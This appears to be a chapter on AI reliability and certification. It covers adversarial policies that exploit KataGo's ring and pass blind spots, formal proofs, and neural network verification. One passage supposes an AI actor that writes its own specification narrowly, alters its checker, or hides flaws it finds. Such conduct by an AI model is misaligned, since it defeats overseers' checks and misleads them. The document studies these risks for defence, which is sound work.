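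Nobody has solved chess, but endgame tablebases store the exact result of every position with up to seven pieces. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used them to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, on three- and four-piece endgames. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. Without search, the program's strong network made about 47,600 mistakes in 20.6 million four-piece positions. With a search of 400 simulations per move, it made 714, or about one in 29,000 positions, and none with three pieces.

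A short search occasionally replaced the network's correct move with a wrong one. In one position, a pawn move wins and a king move only draws. The network slightly favored the pawn move, but it gave a better value to the position after the king move, so searches of up to 1,600 simulations chose the king move. The program played the winning move reliably only from about 2,700 simulations. Haque and colleagues found that deeper search eventually corrected the errors of this kind that they examined, but the amount of search a position needs isn't known in advance, so a fixed budget may be too small.

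In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller added some five-piece endgames and a second program, Stockfish. They set both programs to the same rating, well below Stockfish's full strength. Without search, Stockfish's network chose wrongly in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, compared with 1.32% and 1.07% for Leela's. A search of 400 positions removed many of these errors in the four endgames where they tried it.

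Some of the errors came in positions that look easy. In won positions with king, queen and rook against king and pawn, Stockfish's network chose wrongly only 0.26% of the time. In 87% of those mistakes, White was already attacking the pawn, which human players usually just take.

### KataGo against a perfect opponent

More search brought programs close to perfect play in chess endgames, but the results for Go are less reassuring. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, compared the strongest open-source Go program with an exact solver. They did so partly because similar methods are used in safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars, "where even a tiny mistake can cause big problems". They tested only Go, so any conclusion about cars is an inference.

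No solver can handle a full game of Go on a standard board. One solver handles endgames in which safe stones divide the board into small, separate areas. It works out the value of each area and uses those values to decide where to play next. It can solve puzzles with more than 60 moves left.

The hardest test was a set of 22 problems from a book on the mathematics of Go. White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play, so a one-point mistake loses the game. Most of these problems have only one or two winning moves. Husna and Müller also used versions of the same problems with more clearly separated areas, positions from games that the solver had played out perfectly, and positions from cut-down versions of one problem. The table shows how often KataGo's strong network chose a winning move, alone and with a search of 100 visits (simulations) per move.

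| Test set | Positions | Network alone | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Areas clearly separated | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Perfectly played games | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Cut-down problem | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

KataGo, using 500 visits per move, then played matches against the solver from positions in the last two sets. It won every match from the cut-down problem but kept the win in only 90.8% of those from the perfectly played games. That rate is lower than its 98.3% accuracy on single moves, probably because a player has to get every remaining move right to keep a narrow win.

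Husna and Müller doubled the number of visits per move ten times, up to 102,400. The strong network's accuracy first rose and then fell. In one problem with four winning moves, KataGo began choosing one of them after about 1,600 visits, then switched to a losing move as the search continued. Its estimates for the winning and losing moves were too similar to tell apart. In another problem, the only winning move never stood out, and after 25,600 visits almost all of the search was going to a losing move.

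Extra search helps only if the network's estimates improve further down the tree, as they did in the chess examples. In these Go endgames the errors persisted, especially in long corridors where several moves are worth nearly the same. In those corridors, KataGo often made a simple capture worth slightly less than the best move.

### Opponents trained to find a flaw

An exact solver plays perfectly but doesn't look for its opponent's particular weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to find weaknesses in KataGo. They trained each attacker much as AlphaZero was trained, except that it played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker could run that network on any position but had no access to its weights.

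The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

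Wang and colleagues trained a second attacker against the repaired KataGo and found a more serious flaw. This attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually judges the ring safe until it is too late to save it. At 4,096 visits per move, which they estimate makes KataGo much stronger than any human, the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end home hardware, it still won 72% of 50 games.

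The attacker is a poor Go player that human amateurs can beat. It beats KataGo only because it has found positions that KataGo misjudges. In most of the games KataGo lost, its estimated chance of winning stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before, so an actor's confidence in its own success would have been useless as a warning.

People can use the same method. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without computer help. The expert also won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start. In ordinary play, KataGo has the advantage. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) describes a match in which the world's strongest professional received two extra stones and extra time to make the contest roughly even.

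KataGo had been public since 2019, and many amateurs and professionals had used it to analyse their games. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited either flaw before their work. So in several years of heavy use, players had not found a way to beat the program almost every time, much as random testing can miss a single bad line in a solution tree.

Game theorists measure this kind of weakness by a policy's *exploitability*, the amount the best possible opponent could gain against it beyond the game-theoretic value. Nobody can compute this exactly for Go. Training an attacker gives only a lower bound on exploitability, so a program that beats one attacker may still lose to another.

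### Three defences and the attacks that followed

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-made positions containing these rings, and later increased the share to a few tenths of a percent. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others.

The second defence was to retrain KataGo to beat an attacker, train the attacker to beat the new KataGo, and repeat this for nine rounds. The third was to replace KataGo's convolutional network, which analyses the board by combining local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. Some people suspected that relying on local patterns made large rings hard to judge.

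All three defenses kept the original attacker from winning more than a small share of games. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against each defended program.

| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
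| Nine rounds | Ring, last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the new "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit. It plays as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. The May 2024 network had already trained on examples of this attack and of the ring attack that beat its predecessor, but a further variation of the ring attack still beat it.

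These defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from FAR.AI, the non-profit research institute behind much of this work, reports that the attacker with the 65% win rate won only 27% of games when the December 2023 network used 65,536 visits. The separately trained attacker's win rate against the nine-round defence fell from 81% to 4% when the defender used 4,096 visits instead of 512. KataGo also needed relatively little computing power to learn to resist any particular attack. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually close the gap in KataGo's defences.

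The defended programs still failed to apply what they had learned to slightly different rings, which human players find no harder to handle. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explains that rings can vary in a great many ways, including their size, the space inside them and the strength of the groups around them. They are so rare in self-play that the network sees too few to learn the general pattern. Play-trained networks have the same weakness when a prover has to answer foolish moves, but here an opponent can steer the game towards such positions.

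### What has changed since

The chess and Go experiments date from 2021 to 2024, and the programs have improved since. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports in its announcement *Transformers are here* that KataGo released a transformer-based network in 2026 that misreads fewer complicated fights. The win rates above come from older networks and may not apply to this one. However, the vision transformer was also defeated, so the new design may still have the flaw. That earlier transformer was weaker than KataGo's usual networks, and Tseng and colleagues left open the possibility that a much deeper one would do better.

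*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a newer experiment in the fighting game Street Fighter. Researchers used several methods to train players, then trained a new opponent against the best player from each method. The opponent learned to win more than half its games against every one of them. Almost all of these players were still harder to exploit than a player trained only in single-player mode, so competitive training helped but did not remove their weaknesses.

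*GARIP* (2026) covers the board games Connect Four, Othello, Animal Shogi and Hex. It proposes a training method that pulls the current policy towards a running average of earlier ones, to prevent cycles in self-play, where each new strategy beats the last but loses to an older one. The method helped in games where these cycles occurred. In a game without them, the player trained by ordinary self-play was the hardest to exploit, and a freshly trained opponent won only 25% of games against it. Exploitability therefore depends on the game as well as the training, and the extreme results from Go may not be typical. The opponents had short training runs, though, so longer ones might find more weaknesses.

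### Consistency in general-purpose models

Each of these programs plays only one game. General-purpose language models do a much wider range of tasks. No exact solver exists for those tasks, but researchers can still test the models on questions with obvious answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants.

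The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and variants, the models' average fell to 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. The same models scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough, so they could do every kind of task in the test, though not every time.

Independent errors would explain much of the drop. A model that is right 97% of the time would then get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time. If it had always failed the same 3% of questions, repeating them would not have lowered its score. These failures are therefore more scattered than KataGo's misjudgement of rings, which an opponent can bring about game after game. Scattered errors are easier to reduce by asking several times and comparing the answers, although the exam used ordinary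 questions, not ones from an opponent looking for weaknesses.

The figures are also a poor guide to how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got it wrong at least once in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with it than with text.

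### How much the errors matter

These tests may exaggerate how far strong players fall short of perfect play. Husna and Müller's 22 problems are deliberately narrow, with half a point at stake and few winning moves. On the easier sets, KataGo with a short search was right at least 98% of the time. But the tests also leave out much of the game, because they use only positions that a solver can handle. Nobody knows how often KataGo errs in a crowded middle game, which no solver can check.

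In most games, a player can also win despite small errors. Marvin made 13 wrong moves in the deciding game of the Awari tournament and still won. KataGo often misses the best move too, which doesn't matter when a player is comfortably ahead. Husna and Müller tested it on 125 positions from the perfectly played games where only one kind of move is best in theory. With the strong network and a short search, KataGo chose a winning move 97.6% of the time but the theoretically best kind only 85% of the time.

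When a single failure does little harm, average performance is the right measure. Someone who uses KataGo to review games gets good advice almost every time, and an occasional bad suggestion matters little. Requiring perfect play would be wasteful if it made the tool slower or impossible to build.

However, an average holds only for the opponents and situations that produced it. No one could have predicted from KataGo's record against professionals that a player weaker than most amateurs could beat it 97% of the time. The attackers had an unusual advantage because they could run KataGo's network as often as they liked. But the Go expert needed only the game records, and the original attacker also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, a different program it had never trained on.

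If these results carry over to AI safety, they strengthen the case for proof where something searches for weaknesses, but they don't show that a proof would be available. Go has about 10^172 possible positions, and exact solvers work only on small boards and specially structured endgames. KataGo could not have been released if a proof of correct play had been required first.

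## Finding a proof and checking it

People could rely on a program that errs as often as KataGo if something else caught every error. For example, a program might be given a graph, which is a set of points with lines joining some of them, and asked to paint each point red or blue so that no line joins two points of the same colour.

A simple program paints one point red, its neighbours blue, their neighbours red, and so on. If it finishes without a clash, it returns the colouring. If two neighbouring points end up with the same colour, the program traces both back to the point where their paths split. The two paths and the line between the clashing points form a loop with an odd number of points, called an odd cycle. The program returns this loop as evidence that no colouring exists. Colours have to alternate around a loop, so five points would run red, blue, red, blue, red, and the last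 red point is next to the first.

Either answer is easy to check. For a colouring, the checker looks at each line once and confirms that its ends have different colours. For an odd cycle, it confirms that a line joins each point to the next and the last to the first, and that the number of points is odd. These checks catch a false answer even if the program guessed or its author meant to deceive the user, because a false colouring has a line whose ends share a colour, and a false odd cycle has a missing line or an even number of points.

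The word "certifier" therefore covers two jobs with very different standards. A prover that fails nine times out of ten only needs more attempts, but a checker that even rarely accepts a bad proof is dangerous, especially if the prover makes many attempts. If a checker accepts one bad proof in 1,000 at random, a prover that submits 1,000 bad proofs has about a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted.

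### Evidence for a single answer

A certifying algorithm is a program that returns a certificate with every output. For two-colouring, the trusted base consists only of the checker, the theorem that an odd cycle can't be two-coloured, and the user's graph, so the colouring program doesn't have to be trusted.

This guarantee covers one answer at a time. A bug in the colouring program may stay hidden until an unusual graph triggers it. The checker will then reject the output, which leaves the user with no answer instead of a wrong one. To be sure of a correct answer for every graph, the user would need a proof that the program itself is correct.

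Some problems have short evidence for "yes" but no known short evidence for "no". With three colours instead of two, a valid colouring is still easy to check. But nobody has found a kind of short certificate that works for every graph that can't be three-coloured, and most complexity theorists doubt that any exists.

Logic solvers deal with such problems by writing a log. A SAT solver takes a list of conditions, each of the form "at least one of these holds", and looks for a way to satisfy them all. If it finds one, that is the certificate. Otherwise it records the steps that led to a contradiction. Take four conditions on a guest list:

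1. Ann comes or Bob comes.
2. Ann comes or Bob stays away.
3. Ann stays away or Bob comes.
4. Ann stays away or Bob stays away.

The log needs only two entries. The first is "Ann comes". To check it, the checker supposes that Ann stays away. Condition 1 then requires Bob to come and condition 2 requires him to stay away, which is impossible, so the entry is correct. The second entry is a contradiction. Since Ann comes, condition 3 requires Bob to come and condition 4 requires him to stay away, so no guest list meets all the conditions.

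The checker only follows direct consequences and never guesses. Modern solvers are large, heavily tuned programs, but they are outside the trusted base, which contains the checker and the translation of the original problem into conditions. If the translation is wrong, even a flawless log proves a result about the wrong problem.

Proof logs can be enormous. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek studied whether the whole numbers from 1 up to a given limit can be split into two groups so that neither contains a Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5. They found a split for the numbers up to 7,824, which anyone can check with a short program. They also proved that no split exists for the numbers up to 7,825, and the log of that proof took up almost 200 terabytes.

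### Evidence about a whole program

In 1996 George Necula and Peter Lee proposed *proof-carrying code* for computers that have to run programs from strangers. The owner of the computer publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may write only to a certain region of memory. The stranger sends machine code and a proof that the code obeys the policy. The owner's computer reads the code, lists the conditions that would make it safe (for example, that each address it writes to lies inside the permitted region), and checks that the proof establishes them.

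If someone alters the code in transit, the conditions usually change and the proof no longer matches them. If the proof still matches, the altered code is safe too. The trusted base contains the policy, a description of what each machine instruction does, the program that lists the conditions and the proof checker. It excludes the stranger and the compiler that produced the machine code. Later versions removed the program that lists the conditions from the trusted base by requiring the proof to start from the description of the machine instructions.

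Lean serves the same purpose for a much wider range of statements. A user states a theorem and then writes short commands, such as "simplify" or "argue by induction". Lean runs the commands to build a *proof term*, a complete record of the argument, and a small program called the kernel checks that the term proves the theorem as stated. A buggy command does no harm, because the kernel rejects any faulty term. Slides by Lean (2026), the project behind the language, describe newer automation that also produces ordinary proof terms for the kernel to check.

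Anyone who relies on a Lean proof has to trust Lean's kernel, the axioms, the computer and the statement of the theorem, including every definition it uses. Lean also lets people fill an unproved step with a placeholder, so a user has to confirm that the finished proof contains no placeholders.

People may need to read very little of a proof, as a recent proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. In August 2026 a small team at the AI company Anthropic had its language model Claude prove this in Lean, largely on its own. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group behind the platform that organised the work, reports that the proof took 11 days. It is 13 million lines long, more than five times the size of Lean's main library. The final theorem depends on 29,511 others, which the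 team rechecked afterwards. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and has no gaps. To know what Claude proved, a mathematician needs to read only the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses.

The trusted base grows when people run the program that a proof is about. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes tested a version of the compression library zlib that had a Lean proof of correctness. Fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of random or altered inputs to see what breaks, turned up a buffer overflow, a type of memory error that attackers often exploit. The error was in Lean's runtime, the support code that compiled Lean programs need, and the proof assumed this code was correct.

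### A Go solver that learns where to look

Game solvers can separate guessing from proving in the same way within a single program. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) presents Sanko, which uses depth-first proof-number search with a learned guide. It solves small Go boards under a rule that forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board.

That rule makes stored results hard to reuse. Players can reach the same board by different routes, and a move that was legal after one route may be illegal after another. The cautious solution is to reuse a result only when the set of earlier boards is identical, which rarely happens. Kharma and Schintke prove that much less is enough. Suppose Sanko has proved that Black wins from a certain board and later reaches that board by a new route. The old proof is still valid if three conditions hold:

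- Black's moves in the proof never create a board that has already occurred on the new route. Otherwise the rule would now ban one of those moves.
- Every earlier board that made a white move illegal in the proof has also occurred on the new route. Otherwise White would gain a reply that the proof doesn't answer.
- White has not captured a black stone, on the new route, inside territory that the proof counts as safe for Black. Black may need to play there to remove intruders, and the move could recreate an old board.

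White's moves in the proof may recreate old boards without doing any harm, since White only loses options.

For each proof, Sanko keeps a short summary of the boards instead of a full list. The summary sometimes signals a clash where there is none but never misses a real one. After a false alarm, Sanko has to prove the position again, which takes time. On the 3×7 board, the reuse rule cut the search from 664 billion steps to 112 million without changing the result.

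The learned guide is a simple statistical model with 14 inputs, such as the number of stones and how many groups are close to capture. Kharma and Schintke fitted it to positions that Sanko had already solved. It estimates the probability p that the player to move will win, and Sanko turns this into starting values for the two counts that direct its search:

proof number = 1 + 64 × (−ln p)

disproof number = 1 + 64 × (−ln(1 − p))

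A position with an estimated 90% chance of a win starts with a count of about 8 for proving the win and 148 for disproving it, so a proof looks much easier than a disproof. An even position starts at about 45 for both. A settled position has a count of zero, but the model never assigns a count below 1, so its estimate can't settle a position, even when it is close to 0% or 100%.

On 112 test positions, the learned guide reduced search steps by a factor of 2.8 and time by a factor of 1.9 compared with a hand-written rule. Kharma and Schintke note that "any weights give the same values", because only proofs decide a position. Bad weights could still make a search too slow to finish.

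Sanko solved 5×5 Go in 15.7 minutes with six threads. The previous best under this rule was Randall and colleagues' Expected Work Search, which took 5.25 hours with six processes. Part of the twentyfold speedup comes from hardware, since Sanko ran on a server and the older program on a laptop. Sanko also examined about half as many positions, 1.38 billion against 2.61 billion, although the two programs count them differently. Most of the speedup therefore seems to come from handling each position faster. On a single thread, Sanko solved 4×4 Go 58 times faster, which Kharma and Schintke consider far more than the hardware can explain.

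Sanko can also skip some moves that are almost never useful for the player it is trying to prove the winner, such as filling in that player's own safe space. With fewer moves for that player, the search can miss a win but can't prove a false one, so if the proof fails, Sanko reports "unknown". On a board with a single row of 12 points, Black's win depends on one of the skipped moves, so the shortened search could not prove a result for either side, while the full search found the win.

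Unlike a SAT solver, Sanko doesn't produce a certificate that someone else can check. How to write one is an open problem, because the proofs depend on the route to each position. The proofs' correctness depends on the reuse rule, the shortcuts and the code that implements them, but not on the learned guide. Kharma and Schintke ran about 78,000 tests, many of them comparisons with simpler methods, and found no mismatch. They also deliberately corrupted the solver's stored results 90,883 times, and only one corruption changed a final answer. They have released the program so that others can repeat the runs. Repeating them protects against hardware faults, but a bug in the program would produce the same wrong answer each time. The result can also depend on the rules chosen, since one board's value changes with the rule on repetition.

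### Proofs about software in 2026

Proofs about real software used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how they now take less work, and reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work with the company Theorem.

The two companies took their specifications from existing fuzz tests in Google's OSS-Fuzz project. A fuzz test looks for an input that makes a library crash, so the corresponding statement to prove is that no such input exists. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that, at 239 points where a test passes data to a library, the compiled program exits normally for every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.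 Testing could not establish this, since there are about 10^24 possible inputs of just ten bytes.

Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, a proof language similar to Lean, and Rocq's kernel checked them. The Russian news site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports a total of about 180 million lines of proof. A compiled program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the widely used library libexpat.

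EconoTimes also reports limits to the guarantee. It applies to a model in which each program runs as a single thread on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory. The model also includes a description of how Linux behaves. The guarantee doesn't cover other entry points to the libraries or other kinds of bug, so a library could meet the specification and still return wrong answers. Claude failed to prove some targets, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those too.

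Most PCs and servers have x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes what may be the first published proof of a complete run of a Linux program on x86. Leip explains that verifying compiled code shrinks the trusted base considerably, because nobody has to assume the compiler is free of bugs.

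Google DeepMind chose to verify a more ambitious property than the absence of crashes. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, report that a system called AlphaProof Code verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to machine instructions. They report that the proof is over three million lines of Lean, while press reports say more than six million. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the proof covers only a small test program that handles one-to-one sessions and messages, and not the rest of Signal's library.

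Schock (2026) adds in *AlphaProof Code* that human experts decided what to prove and had to review only about 1% of the code, and that the work took four weeks. The developers also put two previously fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the code. Both times, AlphaProof Code produced a machine-checked proof that the copy was insecure. As in two-colouring, a "no" came with evidence that others could check. Without such evidence, a failure to prove the code secure might mean only that the prover wasn't good enough.

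People had a similar role in a smaller project on liblzma, a library for unpacking compressed files. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) report that AI agents built the proofs for one function across 1,595 sessions, while people kept authority over the models and specifications and Rocq checked the results.

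### When the actor can also be the prover

In the library project, Claude was both actor and prover: it repaired faulty code and wrote proofs. Where a proof covers the repaired code, nobody needs to trust Claude on whether that code can crash. The same general model can therefore fill both roles if a sound checker exists. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) would prefer AI-written code with a proof to hand-written code without one.

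General models have caught up with specialised provers, which looked more necessary a few years ago. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that its system built around AlphaProof scored 28 out of 42 points at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, one short of a gold medal. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an earlier stage in general models' progress, when the coding agent Claude Code was surprisingly good at such proofs but still needed a person to manage the project. The model that proved Fermat's Last Theorem was also general-purpose and needed much less help.

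A comparison from Google DeepMind suggests the same. Its newer system, AlphaProof Nexus, solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The developers then tried a much simpler agent on the same nine problems, and it solved them all, though at greater cost on the harder ones. Because they tried it only on problems the full system could solve, the result doesn't show which would solve more overall. The full system's advantage here was lower cost, as was the advantage of specialised training in games. ARIA, a British research agency, has decided not to fund a dedicated prover.

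Using the same model to act and to find proofs also has an advantage for safety work, because a model that chose a plan for good reasons may be able to turn those reasons into a proof. The two jobs will share blind spots, but as long as the checker is sound, a shared blind spot can prevent a proof from being found but can't make a false one pass. This is an inference from mathematics and ordinary software, since none of the 2026 proofs is about the behaviour of an AI model.

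The arrangement fails if the actor controls the specification. Suppose a warehouse robot has to prove that it never strikes a person, but may also define "strike". It could choose a definition so narrow that no collision counts, and the checker would accept the proof. The arrangement also fails if the actor can alter the checker or add its own axioms.

An AI model that writes its own specification can still be useful for finding bugs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how an Anthropic engineer had Claude Opus 5.5 translate a software toolkit into Lean, which led to 16 sets of fixes. They point out that such a run doesn't yet establish that the code is correct, and that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications and models. Succinct, a cryptography company, had the same experience in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with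 Claude*. Claude could produce proofs with little supervision because wrong ones failed the check, but writing the trusted base was harder than writing the proofs.

People also make mistakes in specifications. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit a benchmark of programming tasks in Lean and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries, all of which the benchmark's creators had accepted.

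The prover's honesty also matters when people treat a failed search as evidence. If an actor looks for flaws in its own plan and reports none, a checker has nothing to examine, and the actor may have missed a flaw or kept quiet about it. Anyone who relies on that report has to either trust the actor or ask for a proof that no flaw exists.

### Where a checker is costly or unavailable

A large certificate can take a lot of computation to check, because the checker has to read all of it. The 200-terabyte log is an extreme case, but the solution tree of a long game can be even larger.

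Most reasoning isn't in a formal language. Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems* contrasts systems that write in Lean with systems that write ordinary mathematical prose, which human experts have to check. Experts are slow and expensive, and they sometimes miss errors. A prover that produces a hundred plausible arguments a day would overwhelm them, whereas a kernel can reject bad proofs continuously.

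In other cases, nobody has written down what to prove. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, observes that people used to ask how to prove something and now ask what they can prove about it. Deciding what to prove was easy for the library proofs because a crash counts as a failure in every program. But many serious bugs cause no crash. A file-sharing service can show one customer another customer's documents while every instruction runs normally. To prove that this never happens, somebody first has to state who may read what, including in awkward cases such as shared folders and former employees.

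Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers bugs in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, which automated tools rarely detect. Anthropic tried four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best. These methods can find violations of an unwritten rule, but they can't certify that none remain.

Much of what people want from an AI system is closer to this second kind of problem. A bank could state exactly that its AI agent must never send more than £500 without a customer's approval, then ask for a proof that its payment software enforces this limit. It has no comparable statement for "gives advice that suits the customer", so a kernel has nothing to check for that part of the agent's work.

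## Putting a certifier around an AI that acts

The bank could enforce its £500 limit in several ways. It could look for a proof that the AI model never requests a larger payment. It could check each request as it arrives. It could prove that the payment software never sends more than £500 without approval, whatever the model requests. It could also build a mathematical model of the whole service, including its customers, and prove that the chance of an unapproved payment stays below an agreed level. Researchers have developed designs of all four kinds. They differ in what people have to trust and whether developers have to change the actor's training.

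### Proving facts about the network itself

A trained neural network is a long but fixed formula. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, called parameters, adds up the results and usually applies a simple function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) defines verification as proving that some property of the output holds for every input in a chosen region. The most studied property is *local robustness*. A network is locally robust on a photo it labels correctly if it gives the same label to every version in which no pixel changes by more than a small amount.

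There are far too many possible inputs to try one by one, so verifiers calculate with ranges. In an example adapted from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, a network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. It computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and outputs z = y₁ + y₂. Since z equals 2x₁, it always stays between −2 and 2. But a verifier that adds the ranges of y₁ and y₂, which are each −2 to 2, gets a range of −4 to 4 for z, so it can't prove that z stays between −3 and 3. The range is too wide because the calculation ignores that y₁ and y₂ depend on the same inputs.

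A verifier can carry formulas in x₁ and x₂ through the layers instead of plain ranges, which gives the exact answer here. It can also split the region into four smaller boxes by halving each input's range. In each box, the simple calculation shows that z stays between −3 and 3, which proves the claim.

Both calculations can overestimate a range but never underestimate it, so an overestimate can leave the result "unknown" but can't produce a false proof. Splitting eventually settles the question, but the verifier has to prove every box, just as a solution tree has to answer every reply. The number of boxes can grow exponentially, and the problem is NP-complete for a common type of network, so no known method is fast in every case. Memory is also a limit, because the best-known verifiers have to fit the network and their calculations onto one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread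 the parameters over two processors, which cut peak memory by 34–39% on some wide networks without changing the results.

The annual VNN-COMP competition shows what these methods can do. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which 13 tools competed. A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong verdict. The table shows some results for the winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines formula-based bounds with splitting.

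| Task | Parameters | Cases | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice for aircraft | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 80 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
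| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The collision-avoidance networks show how much the methods have improved. Some of the original proofs took days, and others never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 cases with a limit of under two minutes per case. In 47 cases the property was false, and the tools returned inputs that break it.

The image classifier was the largest network, and its cases covered changes to anything from a single pixel to the whole image. The vision transformers are more relevant to language models, which have the same basic design. These transformers have at most three layers and label only about 60% of ordinary images correctly, yet the winner could not decide 77 of the 200 cases. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs in all 200, but that result may be unreliable because ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported verdicts on other tasks. A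 false proof would also probably have gone unnoticed, because the designers of the transformer task had removed most cases with known counterexamples.

Eight of the 13 tools in the competition returned at least one wrong or unsupported verdict. The winner returned one such verdict and the fourth-placed tool returned 94. A SAT solver's log lets a small checker catch such errors, but the competition doesn't require a log for its proofs, so anyone who relies on a proof has to trust the whole verifier. The organisers hope to require logs eventually. A team at Stony Brook University used Claude Code to build the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months. The competition recorded no wrong verdicts from Vibecheck, but relying on its proofs means trusting AI-written code.

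For a language model, the region of inputs can contain too many inputs to check individually. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model may have to try every possible input, and the number of inputs grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10^47 prompts of ten tokens. The paper argues that practical verification needs sets of inputs whose structure a proof can use.

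The competition's sentence task shows one way to provide such a structure. A language model turns a sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network uses them to decide whether the sentence is a user asking if they are talking to a robot. The designers reworded each sentence in several ways, drew a box around the resulting numbers and asked for a proof that the small network answers correctly throughout the box. A successful proof still leaves out the language model that produces the numbers, and a new rewording could land outside the box.

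Network verification often requires changing how the actor is trained. The ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, so developers who want proofs use *certified training*, which rewards narrow ranges as well as correct answers. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks trained this way on a standard set of small photos. One labels 84% of the photos correctly, and a verifier could prove 66% both correct and stable under changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness scale. A wider version is slightly more accurate, at 85%, but harder to certify. The verifier proved this for only 60% of the photos, partly because it ran out of time on 14%.

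Most support for this approach comes from universities, though some companies that build safety-critical machines are interested. Collins Aerospace, for example, contributed networks that predict how long aircraft parts will last.

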